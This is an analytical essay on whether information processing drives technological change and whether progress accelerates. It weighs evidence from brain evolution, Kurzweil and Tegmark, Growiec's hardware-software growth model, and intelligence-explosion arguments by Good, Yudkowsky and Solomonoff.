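# Whether information processing now drives technological change, and whether that would make progress accelerate

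## What the claim says

Human technology has changed enormously over the past fifty thousand years, while the human brain has changed rather little. Many writers conclude that most technological change comes from accumulated knowledge and, lately, digital software (instructions that computers execute, including AI models). Some also predict that progress will speed up as software takes over work that only brains used to do. Writers often treat these as one claim, but the first is about what causes technological change and the second is about how fast it happens.

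The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in 2017 that human DNA has not evolved dramatically in 50,000 years, while the information that people keep in brains, books and computers has exploded. The passage appears in *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, an excerpt from his book *Life 3.0* published in Scientific American.

His premise about biology is roughly right. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, held brains of around 1,400 millilitres, well within today's range. But the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018) reports that scans of fossil braincases showed the fully rounded modern shape only in fossils younger than 35,000 years. After brain size had reached its present range, *Homo sapiens* went through what *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* calls "explosive increases in cumulative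 culture". Cumulative culture is knowledge that people pass on and improve until no individual could have invented it alone.

Researchers disagree about whether brain size then held steady. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, averaged skull measurements over 100-year slices and found no trend across 300,000 years. DeSilva and colleagues, who had compiled the measurements, replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that this method gives one odd skull from a thinly sampled century the same weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They put the loss at 100 to 150 cubic centimetres over the past 10,000 years. The dispute hardly affects the puzzle, because brains either kept their size or lost up to a tenth of it, so growth in brain size did not produce the microchip.

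Genetic change is a more serious qualification. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people and found 479 places in the genome where natural selection had favoured one variant over another, mostly within the last 10,000 years. A combined score of the variants associated today with higher marks on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 of a standard deviation. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* warns against reading this as Europeans becoming smarter, since those variants may have spread for some other reason. The anthropologist John Hawks points out in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that researchers build such scores from living people, so the scores may not carry over to ancient populations with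 different patterns of linkage between variants. Most of the rise also came before about 2,000 years ago, and the trend had faded towards zero by the time printing, steam power and computing arrived.

### Four separate claims

The idea that information processing drives technological change and makes it accelerate contains at least four claims:

1. Accumulated knowledge, rather than change in human biology, drove technological change in the past.
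2. Digital information processing drives most technological change now.
3. As innovation comes to rest more on information, the overall rate of technological change goes up.
4. Software that improves software makes that rate keep rising.

A reader can accept any one of these claims without accepting the next. If technology improved by 1 percent a year forever and knowledge were responsible for all of it, claim 1 would be true but progress would never speed up. Claim 2 could be true even while progress as a whole slows, because computers could be responsible for most of a shrinking total. This second case is plausible. *Hardware and software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) cites an estimate that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58 percent a year from the 1980s, and it also lists a slowdown in productivity growth among the trends of the same decades.

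Claim 3 could be true without claim 4. Computers might raise growth from 2 to 3 percent a year, and growth might then stay at 3. Claim 4 requires a feedback loop, in which better software helps write still better software and each round comes faster than the last. This loop might operate only in software and leave housing or surgery much as they were. It might also start in ten years even if claim 2 is false today.

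### Fast growth and acceleration

Claims 3 and 4 concern acceleration, which here means a rise in the percentage growth rate. In everyday speech, people tend to call any curve that bends upwards "accelerating". Two invented series show the difference.

| Year | Series A | Growth of A | Series B | Growth of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | – | 100.0 | – |
| 1 | 110.0 | 10% | 102.0 | 2% |
| 2 | 121.0 | 10% | 105.1 | 3% |
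| 3 | 133.1 | 10% | 109.3 | 4% |
| 4 | 146.4 | 10% | 114.7 | 5% |

Series A grows faster than Series B in every year of the table, and it adds more each year than the year before (10, then 11, then 12.1). But its growth rate is constant, so it is not accelerating. Series B is accelerating because its growth rate is rising, even though it is still lower than Series A's. Doubling times can be used as the same test, since they shrink when growth accelerates and stay constant when growth is steady, however short they are.

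Much of the evidence cited for acceleration shows only fast growth. Growiec and colleagues report that data volume, processing power and bandwidth double every two to three years, while world GDP doubles every 20 to 30. These are growth rates of roughly 26 to 41 percent a year and 2.3 to 3.5 percent a year. The first is far higher, but neither figure shows a growth rate that is rising.

A gap in speeds can produce a higher overall rate in one way, which claim 3 relies on. The faster sector's share of the economy has to grow. Suppose digital goods make up a tenth of the economy and improve by 20 percent a year, while everything else improves by 1 percent. The weighted average is 2.9 percent. If digital goods grow to three tenths of the economy, the average rises to 6.7 percent, although neither sector has sped up. If digital goods instead get so cheap that people spend only 2 percent of their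 money on them, the average falls to about 1.4 percent.

### What counts as information

Claim 2 is true but uninformative about computers if information processing is defined broadly, as storing, transmitting and transforming information, whether in brains, on paper or in computers. Every invention involves some of that. Somebody had to work out how to haft an axe, remember the method and show it to somebody else. If every idea counts as information, then information drives all technological change, and it did so in the Stone Age as well.

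Growiec and colleagues offer a clear example, because they are open about the choice. They divide the inputs to production into two factors. The hardware factor is whatever performs physical action, including muscles, machines and computers. The software factor is all the instructions, including human skill and know-how as well as digital code. New theories, catalogued facts and blueprints are all instructions or information, so on this scheme all technological progress belongs to the software factor. A more precise tool counts as better software, but a lorry that carries a bigger load on the same fuel, or a chip that does more computations on the same energy, counts as more hardware and therefore not as technological progress.

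They argue from physics that there can be more or less physical work but not better or worse work, so any improvement must lie in the instructions. This is a respectable modelling choice, but it provides no evidence for claim 2, because the definitions settle the answer before any data are examined. Tegmark's usage has the same effect, since he counts everything a person has learned as "software", including how to walk and tell jokes.

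Another mistake is to test the claim by counting bits. Growiec and colleagues quote a 2016 estimate that the share of the world's information in digital form rose from less than 1 percent in the mid-1980s to more than 99 percent. This measures how people store information, not how much that information contributes to technological change. A holiday video takes up far more storage than the design of a jet engine but doesn't contribute more to technological change.

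The claim becomes substantive when it is about digital processing, because it could then be false. The question is how much of today's improvement would have happened later, or not at all, without computers. For example, a chemist might find a promising battery material by simulation in a week, then spend four years getting it to work in a factory. No definition settles how much of that battery to credit to the computer, but there is an answer to how much later it would have arrived without the simulation, even if that answer is hard to find.

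### Three measures of technological change

Technological change is improvement in what people can make or do with given resources. Researchers measure it in three main ways, and their conclusions can depend on which one they use.

The most direct measure is performance, meaning what a device or method achieves per unit of money, time or energy. Growiec and colleagues cite estimates that the energy computers need for a given amount of computation has halved about every year and a half for 60 years. They also cite an estimate that, since 2012, the compute (computing power) that language models need for the same result has halved roughly every eight months. Such figures are concrete, but each covers a single technology. No natural unit exists for adding a faster chip to a stronger steel, and a researcher who picks computing as the example will find rates of progress typical of computing.

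Patents cover many fields, and anyone can count them and sort them by subject. But a simple count gives a patent on a transistor the same weight as one on a slightly different bottle cap. Companies also keep some inventions secret, and filing habits differ between industries and change with the law. A rise in computing's share of patents may mean that more invention happens in computing, or only that computing firms file more.

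Productivity is output per unit of input, and it is the only one of the three measures that covers a whole economy in a common unit, money. It weights each improvement by how much people spend on the thing improved. If the cost of something that takes 1 percent of spending halves, the economy saves half a percent of its spending. So a chip can double in performance and generate forty patents but barely raise productivity, even when all three are measured correctly. Productivity has gaps too, mainly free services and quality gains that price statistics miss.

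Economists get at productivity through growth accounting, which splits the growth of output into the contributions of each input and a remainder. In the simplest version there are two inputs, capital and labour:

growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour) + remainder

Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and labour by 1 percent, and capital earns 40 percent of income. Capital then contributes 1.6 points of the growth and labour 0.6. The remaining 0.8 points are growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that the measured inputs do not explain. Economists commonly read it as technological change, but it also includes the effects of better management, upswings in the business cycle and measurement errors.

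The way statisticians count software also complicates claim 2. When a company buys software, they can record the purchase as investment, and the software then enters the calculation as capital. A good part of computers' contribution to growth can therefore be counted under capital, leaving little in the remainder. Two economists could report that digital software contributed a great deal to the same economy and that its technological change was slow, without contradicting each other.

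### Complements and substitutes

How much fast-improving software can speed up progress elsewhere depends on how easily it can replace the other inputs to production. Butter and margarine are substitutes because a cook with plenty of one can manage without the other. A recipe and an oven are complements, since more recipes do not help a cook who has no oven.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the use of one input rises relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent. Inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The dividing line is 1 because above it, people buy so much more of the cheaper input that its share of spending grows, while below it that share shrinks. The average fell to 1.4 percent in the case where the elasticity was below 1.

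The size of the effect is easy to underrate. Take a standard production function in which two inputs, software and everything else, start at 1 and matter equally. Hold everything else fixed and let software grow:

| Software | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 266 |

If the inputs are substitutes, output can grow without limit as the software improves. If they are complements, output can never exceed 2, however good the software gets, and most of the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement.

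The same two inputs can also switch from one case to the other. Growiec and colleagues describe a mental task with two steps, where a program can do the first and only a person can do the second. The program replaces the person in the first step, but the two are complements over the whole task because the program's output is useless until a person does the second step. Once a program can do that step too, they are no longer complements. Much of the disagreement over claims 3 and 4 is about how many tasks have a step that only a person can do, and how long that will remain true.

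Growiec and colleagues list forecasts ranging from long stagnation, through steady growth with limited automation, to faster growth and a technological singularity. Three broad views underlie the disagreement about technology. The first, which Tegmark holds in one form and Growiec and colleagues in another, is that software is taking over from the brain and will speed up progress as a result. The second is that better minds would speed up progress more than a larger store of knowledge would. The third is that slow-changing inputs set the pace of progress, however quickly software improves.

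## The view that software is taking over from the brain and will speed up progress

Writers who hold this view treat human knowledge as part of a much longer history in which faster ways of processing information have repeatedly taken over from slower ones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Tegmark both argue mainly from that history. The economist Jakub Growiec and his co-authors also offer a model of the economy, from which readers can work out how much faster growth would be and under what conditions.

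### Each stage builds the next

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that evolution speeds up because the methods it produces at one stage become the tools of the next. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he applies the same law to both.

Kurzweil's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, sorts this history by where the information resides. It was first held in the structure of atoms and molecules, then in DNA, which recorded what had worked, and then in nervous systems, which could process information within an animal's lifetime. Brains capable of abstract thought then produced technology, the fourth and current epoch. Kurzweil expects two more epochs, one in which technology merges with human intelligence and another in which intelligence spreads through the universe. To show how much faster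 technology advances than brains evolve, he notes that the most advanced mammals gained about one cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, while computers roughly double in capacity every year. He concedes that neither brain size nor computing capacity determines intelligence on its own.

Computer design is the clearest example of one stage building the next. In a talk published by Edge, Kurzweil recalls that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. By the time of the talk, designers set some high-level parameters and computers worked out twelve levels of intermediate design.

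Kurzweil estimates that the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade. On that basis, the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to apply the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is closer to 14,800 years. His evidence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, in which the gaps between events shrink steadily towards the present. Fifteen lists from different sources show much the same pattern.

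This is weak evidence because all these lists were drawn up by people living around the year 2000, who knew far more about recent events than remote ones. A list that has separate entries for the personal computer and the Web, fourteen years apart, but only a handful for the whole Stone Age could show shrinking gaps between entries even if the pace of invention had never changed. Combining fifteen lists averages out disagreements about dates but does not remove a bias they all share.

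His data on computing are better, because they measure performance. He plotted the speed per 1,000 dollars of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Speed for a given cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Because the doubling time shrank, this is acceleration in the strict sense, though only within computing.

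Kurzweil also gives a small mathematical model of why this happens. Let V be the power of a computer of given cost, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and C₁ and C₂ constants:

V = C₁ × W

yearly increase in W = C₂ × V

Better knowledge leads to better computers, which add to knowledge faster. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a yearly increase in W of C₁ × C₂ × W, which is a constant percentage of W. If that percentage is 30, computers improve by 30 percent a year indefinitely. The feedback loop therefore produces steady exponential growth, with no acceleration.

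Kurzweil gets acceleration by adding N, the amount the world spends on computing. The yearly increase in W becomes C₂ × N × V, so the growth rate of W is C₁ × C₂ × N, and it doubles whenever spending doubles. In the final formula he prints, the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, which is slower than his equations imply. Spending on computers rose from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with revenue above a trillion dollars by 2005. But spending on computing can outgrow the economy only while computing is a small enough part of it. After that, N can grow no faster than the economy, so continued acceleration depends on computers making the rest of the economy grow faster too.

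Kurzweil accepts that every individual technology runs into limits, and that its performance follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. He argues that computing as a whole keeps growing because a new method takes over when the old one is exhausted. Integrated circuits were the fifth such method, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. The four past transitions make another one plausible, but they don't show that a new method will always follow.

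### Why shared knowledge changes faster than DNA

Tegmark explains in more detail why culture could overtake biology. His Scientific American excerpt describes life as a self-replicating information-processing system and divides it into three stages:

- In Life 1.0, both body and behaviour evolve. A bacterium swims towards sugar because its DNA contains the procedure, and it cannot learn another.
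- In Life 2.0, the body still evolves but the organism learns much of its behaviour. Humans belong here.
- In Life 3.0, which does not exist yet, life also designs its own hardware.

Learning has an advantage over genetic evolution partly because the brain can hold more information than DNA. Tegmark estimates that the connections in a human brain can store about 100 terabytes, while human DNA stores about one gigabyte. The genome has no room for English, so no infant could be born speaking it. Learned behavior can also change faster. Bacteria may need many generations to evolve resistance to an antibiotic, whereas a girl who finds out she has a peanut allergy changes her diet at once. Through speech and writing, people can then copy what one person has learned into other brains, so the knowledge can outlast that person.

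This explains well why technology changed while biology barely did (claim 1). Tegmark also says that the growth of shared knowledge has sped up because each breakthrough, from language and writing to computers and the internet, made the next one possible. But he gives no measure of the pace, and inventions that each depend on the one before could still arrive at regular intervals.

### A model with two inputs

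Growiec and colleagues turn the same idea into an equation for the output of an economy:

Y = F(L + K, H + Ψ)

The first bracket holds the hardware factor, which performs physical action, and the second holds the software factor, which supplies the instructions.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | Output, or GDP |
| L = ζN | Human physical labour: the number of workers, N, times the physical work that each can do, ζ |
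| K | Physical capital: all machines, including computers |
| χK | Compute: the share χ of physical capital that can run programs |
| H = AhN | Human cognitive work: technological knowledge, A, times average skill, h, times the number of workers, N |
| Ψ = AψχK | Digital software: technological knowledge, A, times the skill of the algorithms, ψ, times compute, χK |

The function F describes how the two factors combine. The factors are complements, and production needs some of each. F has constant returns to scale, so doubling both factors doubles output. The plus signs imply that muscles and machines are interchangeable, and that people's thinking and digital software are too, which is a strong assumption.

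People and programs draw on the same stock of knowledge, A. Skill has an upper limit in both cases, since nobody can rewire a brain and no program can perform a task better than perfectly. In the long run, H and Ψ therefore differ because of their last terms, which are the number of people for H and the amount of compute for Ψ. Firms can buy more compute per person every year, while the number of brains per person stays at one.

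Suppose people supply 100 units of the software factor and programs supply 1. If compute grows by 25 percent a year while the workforce and everyone's skills stay the same, programs overtake people after 21 years. After 40 years, people supply about 1.3 percent of the total.

### What was scarce at each stage

Growiec and colleagues use the equation to describe economic history as a series of stages, each with a different scarce input. Because hardware and software are complements, the scarce one limits output and tends to earn a growing share of income.

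| Stage | Starts around | Output once the stage is mature | Scarce input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | – | N × F(ζ, Ah) | Muscle power and land |
| Industrial | 1800 | F(K, AhN) | Human cognitive work |
| Digital | 1980 | K × F(1, Aψχ) | Compute |

Before industrialization, there were no machines with their own source of power and no programs. Hardware consisted of human muscles and a fixed amount of land. Better knowledge could raise output per worker, but even unlimited knowledge could not have raised it past a certain ceiling.

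Steam engines and other powered machines removed that ceiling because people could keep building more of them. Physical capital then grew faster than the supply of instructions, which still came entirely from human brains, so skilled thinking became scarce. The paper links this scarcity to the long rise in wages and in the rewards for education. In a mature industrial economy, output per worker grows at the same rate as technological knowledge.

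The digital stage began when programs started to supply some of the instructions. People still supply most of them, and software remains the scarcer factor. The formula in the table applies only at the end of this stage, when programs can do all the cognitive work.

The model is meant to explain the trends that follow technological revolutions, not the revolutions themselves. In its pre-industrial equation, knowledge could grow forever without producing a steam engine, because the model takes the arrival of machines as given. Yet the largest rise in the growth rate that it describes happened when machines arrived. So the history shows that the model can fit past accelerations, but is not evidence that information processing caused them.

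### Why output would grow as fast as compute

The prediction of faster growth follows in four steps:

1. Compute grows faster than the workforce, so programs eventually supply nearly all the software factor, which becomes roughly AψχK. Machines likewise supply nearly all the hardware, which becomes roughly K.
2. Output is then about F(K, AψχK). With constant returns, K can come outside the bracket, which gives K × F(1, Aψχ).
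3. As knowledge grows, the second input inside the bracket becomes very large while the first stays at 1. Hardware and software are complements, so F(1, Aψχ) rises towards a ceiling.
4. Output is therefore about a constant times K, and it grows at the same percentage rate as K.

The same reasoning gives a different answer for an industrial economy, where all instructions come from people. The software factor is then AhN, and adding machines cannot raise output beyond a certain multiple of it. Growth depends on how quickly people add to knowledge, and has been about 2 to 3 percent a year. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare the two cases using a later version of the model. Which case applies depends on whether output still needs human thinking.

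The paper puts the growth of compute at 20 to 30 percent a year, in line with Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards more powerful chips. If compute kept growing at that pace, the economy would eventually grow at the same rate. An economy growing by 2.5 percent a year is 28 percent larger after ten years, while one growing by 25 percent a year is more than nine times as large.

The broad conclusion does not depend on dividing the economy into hardware and software. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, find that standard growth models also predict a substantial acceleration once they include a substitute for human labour at a realistic cost.

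The figure of 20 to 30 percent is much less secure than the argument about substitution. Growiec and colleagues take it from the historical record of computing, which is not clear. They also quote a growth rate of 58 percent for general-purpose computing capacity and attribute both figures to the same 2011 study.

Compute's past growth also came while it was a small part of the economy, so a growing share of investment could go to it. Once hardware makes up nearly all the productive inputs, it can grow only as fast as the economy can reinvest its output. If an economy invests a quarter of its output each year and a tenth of its hardware wears out, annual output would have to be 1.4 times the value of the entire hardware stock for hardware to grow by 25 percent. The model does not show that output would reach this level. Growiec and Prettner also assume that shortages of energy and the other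 equipment computers need will not hold growth back, although they list electricity grids, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation as possible obstacles.

### Compute as the final limit

Once software has taken over from the brain, the limit is the supply of computers rather than software. Programs cost almost nothing to copy, so they can spread to every available computer, and the economy then runs short of computers to run them on. Better algorithms still help, but by less and less.

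Growiec and colleagues expect income to shift to the owners of compute, the scarce input, with their share rising towards the whole of output and the share going to human workers falling towards zero. Growiec (2020), in *What Will Drive Long-Run Growth in the Digital Age?*, calls research and development the main engine of growth since the Industrial Revolution, and expects the accumulation of programmable hardware to replace it if all essential production or research tasks become automated.

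This makes the prediction an odd fit for the claim that better information processing speeds up technological change. In the paper, new ideas count as technological progress, while more powerful chips count as additional hardware. Output in the paper's fully automated economy grows ten times faster than today, but mainly because there is more hardware. If technological change were measured by chip performance instead, it would be rapid in the same economy.

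The growth rate also levels off, after climbing from perhaps 3 percent to perhaps 25 percent during the transition. That would support claim 3, that the overall rate goes up, but not claim 4, that it keeps rising.

The paper argues that a further rise would require another revolution in hardware. It describes a hypothetical stage in which a new kind of computing device, perhaps a quantum computer, takes over from existing machines and multiplies much faster. It rejects the idea that ordinary hardware could become more efficient without limit, since physics sets a minimum energy for each computation.

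### People and software as substitutes

The acceleration depends on programs replacing human thinking throughout the economy, which Growiec and colleagues do not find in the data. When they fit the model to the United States from 1968 to 2019, they replace the model's plus signs with a more flexible formula, because many tasks in those years still needed a person. In the fitted version, machines and physical labour are perfect substitutes, but human and digital cognition are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.36.

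Treating human and digital cognition as perfect substitutes changes the results greatly. The table below uses the fitted values in the paper's formula, holding human work and physical capital at their average levels for the period and increasing only digital software. The right-hand column changes only the elasticity between human and digital cognition, so that the two become perfect substitutes.

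| Digital software | Output, elasticity 0.36 | Output, perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 5.02 |
| 1,000 | 1.12 | 10.9 |
| Unlimited | 1.12 | 61 |

An infinite supply of digital software would have raised output by about 12 percent under the elasticity of substitution that fits the past, and about 61-fold under perfect substitution, at which point the fixed stock of hardware would have prevented further growth.

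The value of 0.36 is rough. The authors had no earlier estimates, so they chose six parameters that together roughly reproduced average growth, labour's share of income and the extra pay for cognitive work. Other combinations might fit nearly as well. When they allowed for changes in the content of jobs over time, they got 0.39, still far below 1. Human cognitive work accounts for more of past American growth than digital software does in the version with 0.36, but less in the version with 0.39.

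Past complementarity between people and programs does not refute the prediction, because on this view they would become substitutes once programs can do every essential step of a task. The full acceleration would therefore come near the end of automation rather than building up evenly.

This also makes the prediction hard to test. The model implies slow growth while some essential tasks still need people, so slow growth today does not count against it. Rapid progress in software today is not evidence for the acceleration, because it is compatible with both columns of the table.

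Growiec and Prettner relax the condition in two respects. Substitution need not be perfect, although the elasticity has to exceed some threshold above 1 that depends on the rest of the model. Fully automating either production or research is also enough. But they make the condition more demanding by counting managerial, political and military decisions among the tasks that production requires, so people who kept those decisions would slow everything else down. They expect competition to push firms and governments to hand such decisions over to AI. Progress in software alone would not bring this about, because it also depends on what people choose to do.

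### If some tasks always need people

If full automation never arrives, human thinking remains the scarce input indefinitely and the rate of growth depends on research. Growiec and colleagues describe research with an equation much like the one for output:

new ideas per year = Φ(L + K, A^φ × (hN + ψχK))

Here Φ plays the same part as F, and the exponent φ shows how much existing knowledge helps people to find more. It leads to two scenarios:

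- **Balanced growth (φ of 1 or more).** Existing knowledge helps research at least as much as it helps production. Growth continues at 2 to 3 percent a year or slightly more, and investment in research equipment sustains it even if the population stops growing.
- **Secular stagnation (φ below 1).** Knowledge helps research less than it helps production, perhaps because the easier discoveries come first. The economy keeps growing, but the growth rate declines.

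Economists disagree about the size of φ. The spread of digital software does not raise the growth rate anywhere near tenfold in either scenario.

Growiec and colleagues nevertheless treat full automation as their baseline. They assume that no physical obstacle prevents a program from doing any cognitive task that a person can do. They point out that a human brain has a fixed capacity, while a program can use as much compute as its owner can supply. AI systems can also learn from data and may eventually improve their own design. Finally, they cite the opinions of AI researchers, many of whom expect such systems to arrive. Growiec and Prettner list forecasts, ranging from 2027 to 2047, of when AI will outperform people at every economically valuable task.

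These arguments make a good case that full automation is possible, but they are less informative about whether it will reach every essential task, as the model requires. A program that could in principle do a surgeon's or a judge's work might still lack a suitable robot body or legal permission, or cost more than the person. The forecasts do not settle this, since many concern what AI will be able to do, and the acceleration would begin only after people were using it across the economy.

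## The view that better minds would speed up progress more than a larger store of knowledge

In Growiec's model, a program that takes over a person's work adds to the amount of thinking in the economy. Other writers put more weight on the quality of thinking. They argue that the minds producing knowledge determine how fast it grows, and that nobody has yet been able to replace those minds with better ones. They expect that better minds would speed up progress far more than giving the same minds more information.

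### Machines that design better machines

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

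The machine could, almost by definition, design a better one, but this might not lead to an explosion because the improvements might shrink. If the first machine is 10 percent better than its designers, the second 5 percent better than the first, the third 2.5 percent better than the second, and the gains keep halving, the machines level off at about 21 percent better than the original designers. Good's argument needs the premise that a given increase in intelligence must produce an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on this premise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

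Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) start from a less demanding point, human-level AI, and describe a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. A human-level machine could already do AI research, so its work would improve the machine itself. In *The coming technological singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge saw no reason why intelligent machines would not create still more intelligent ones in less and less time. Acceleration depends on this claim about timing, since progress need not speed up if a better machine arrives once every thirty years.

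### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky treats the dispute over Good's argument as a question about returns on investment. Building larger or faster computers, or improving algorithms, produces more capable thinking, some of which can be used to make the next improvement. He calls the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

He illustrates it with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron brings about. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Applied loosely to intelligence, this gives three cases:

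- With k well below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. Suppose an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gains only the natural logarithm of that, 6.908 units. Reinvesting the gain raises it to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- With k slightly above 1, AI adds to growth much as human inventors do now, and the economy moves gradually to a faster rate.
- With k far above 1 and little delay between rounds, one AI could overtake everyone else in a short time.

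The delay can matter as much as k. The Chicago reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its neutron level every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. With the same k and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion relies on investments that an AI can make quickly, such as rewriting its own code or renting more computers, rather than slow ones such as building a chip factory.

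A constant k above 1 with a constant delay gives only steady exponential growth. For the growth rate to rise, k must increase or the delay must shrink as the system gets smarter. Yudkowsky expects a smarter system to find improvements faster, but he doesn't estimate how much faster.

Computer chess shows that better algorithms can improve play more than extra computing power. Yudkowsky gives Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. A player with that rating advantage should score about 95 percent of the points. But ordinary human programmers wrote the better program, and Yudkowsky notes that chess software improved especially quickly once people began publishing their code, so a larger store of shared knowledge could explain the gain just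 as well as better minds could.

### The difference between chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same anatomy, yet people have landed on the Moon. By his figures, evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. If each gain in intelligence had required ten times as much selection as the one before, the second step should have taken much longer than the first.

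He also cites the growth of the human brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When evolution made brains more efficient, our ancestors could have done the same thinking with smaller ones and saved energy. Their brains grew instead, so additional thinking must still have been worth the energy it used.

Natural selection improved these brains at a pace that did not depend on how clever they were. A mind that could redesign itself would use each improvement to make the next. Yudkowsky therefore expects such a mind either to get stuck, if it starts out too weak to make useful changes, or to improve faster and faster.

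The fossil evidence only weakly supports this. Nobody can measure how much intelligence each of the two steps added, so comparing how long they took does not reveal the returns. Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence probably intensified as well, in which case a shorter period could have included more selection.

A more serious objection is that much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from humans being more numerous and able to pass on what they learn, rather than from individual intelligence. If most of the gain came from first becoming able to accumulate knowledge, a more intelligent machine could not repeat it. Yudkowsky replies that communication isn't enough, because chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. He also doubts that humans are near the limit of sharing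 knowledge, since an AI could copy an expert's skill exactly, while each human student has to learn it from the beginning.

The reply shows that a capable brain was necessary, but not that a better one would bring a gain of similar size. Yudkowsky allows that going from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating a little might matter more than going from a little to nearly perfect accumulation. Most technology also appeared long after the brain reached its modern size, which is another reason for caution.

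### Constant minds and growing knowledge

Yudkowsky agrees that human brains hardly changed while people built up their technology. This fits his view because something constant can still limit the speed of a process. Human brains were about the same in 1000 and 1900, so they cannot explain why technology differed between those years, but they may explain why the change took nine centuries.

Suppose human researchers double useful knowledge every 30 years. Researchers who thought twice as fast might do it in 15. If that new knowledge let them double their own speed again, the next doubling of knowledge would take 7.5 years. Human researchers could never double their own speed this way, however much they learned. So even if culture produced nearly all past progress, progress could still accelerate sharply once researchers could improve the minds doing the research.

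This view also implies that past trends are a poor guide to what happens when minds change. Yudkowsky compares this to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a pattern observed under one government policy may not survive a change of policy. He once asked Kurzweil why his chart of computing power showed the same trend continuing even after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought they should make it steeper. A mind a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in about half a minute, and he saw no reason it should still need 18 months to design the next chip.

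The objection to extending a curve without asking what produces it is fair, but it leaves the view hard to test. If all recorded history took place with the same kind of mind, we cannot use the historical record to estimate how much a better one would add. Yudkowsky says his model makes only vague qualitative predictions.

### Researchers who run on their own computers

The case is easiest to put into numbers for minds that are faster rather than smarter. Suppose computer speed doubles every two years when humans do the research. Now run the researchers as programs on those computers. They still need two years of their own time for each doubling, but after the first one they think twice as fast, so the second takes them one calendar year. The third takes six months. The total is:

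2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

An unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years, or into about 2.9 years if the researchers upgraded continuously instead of waiting for each doubling to finish. This is acceleration in the strict sense, because the growth rate itself keeps doubling.

An earlier model by Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, also reaches infinity in a finite time, but by adding researchers rather than speeding them up. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, R the yearly spending on artificial researchers, and A a constant:

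yearly increase in c = R × x

growth rate of x = A × c

More researchers make the cost of computing fall faster, and as it falls, the same money buys more researchers. Solomonoff set A so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. If yearly spending would buy the equivalent of a tenth of the human community at the starting price, c reaches infinity in about 11 years. With ten times that spending it takes less than five years, and with a tenth of it, between 21 and 22. He thought the infinity showed that the equations break down, and expected perhaps a hundredfold increase in research capacity over those 11 years.

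Yudkowsky (1996) stated the four-year version in a message to the Extropians mailing list. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each new step. Yudkowsky answered that no task could get harder faster than computers would improve if the researchers designing them also ran on them. Hanson (1996) replied the next day that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show why computing power would double every two years of the researchers' own time.

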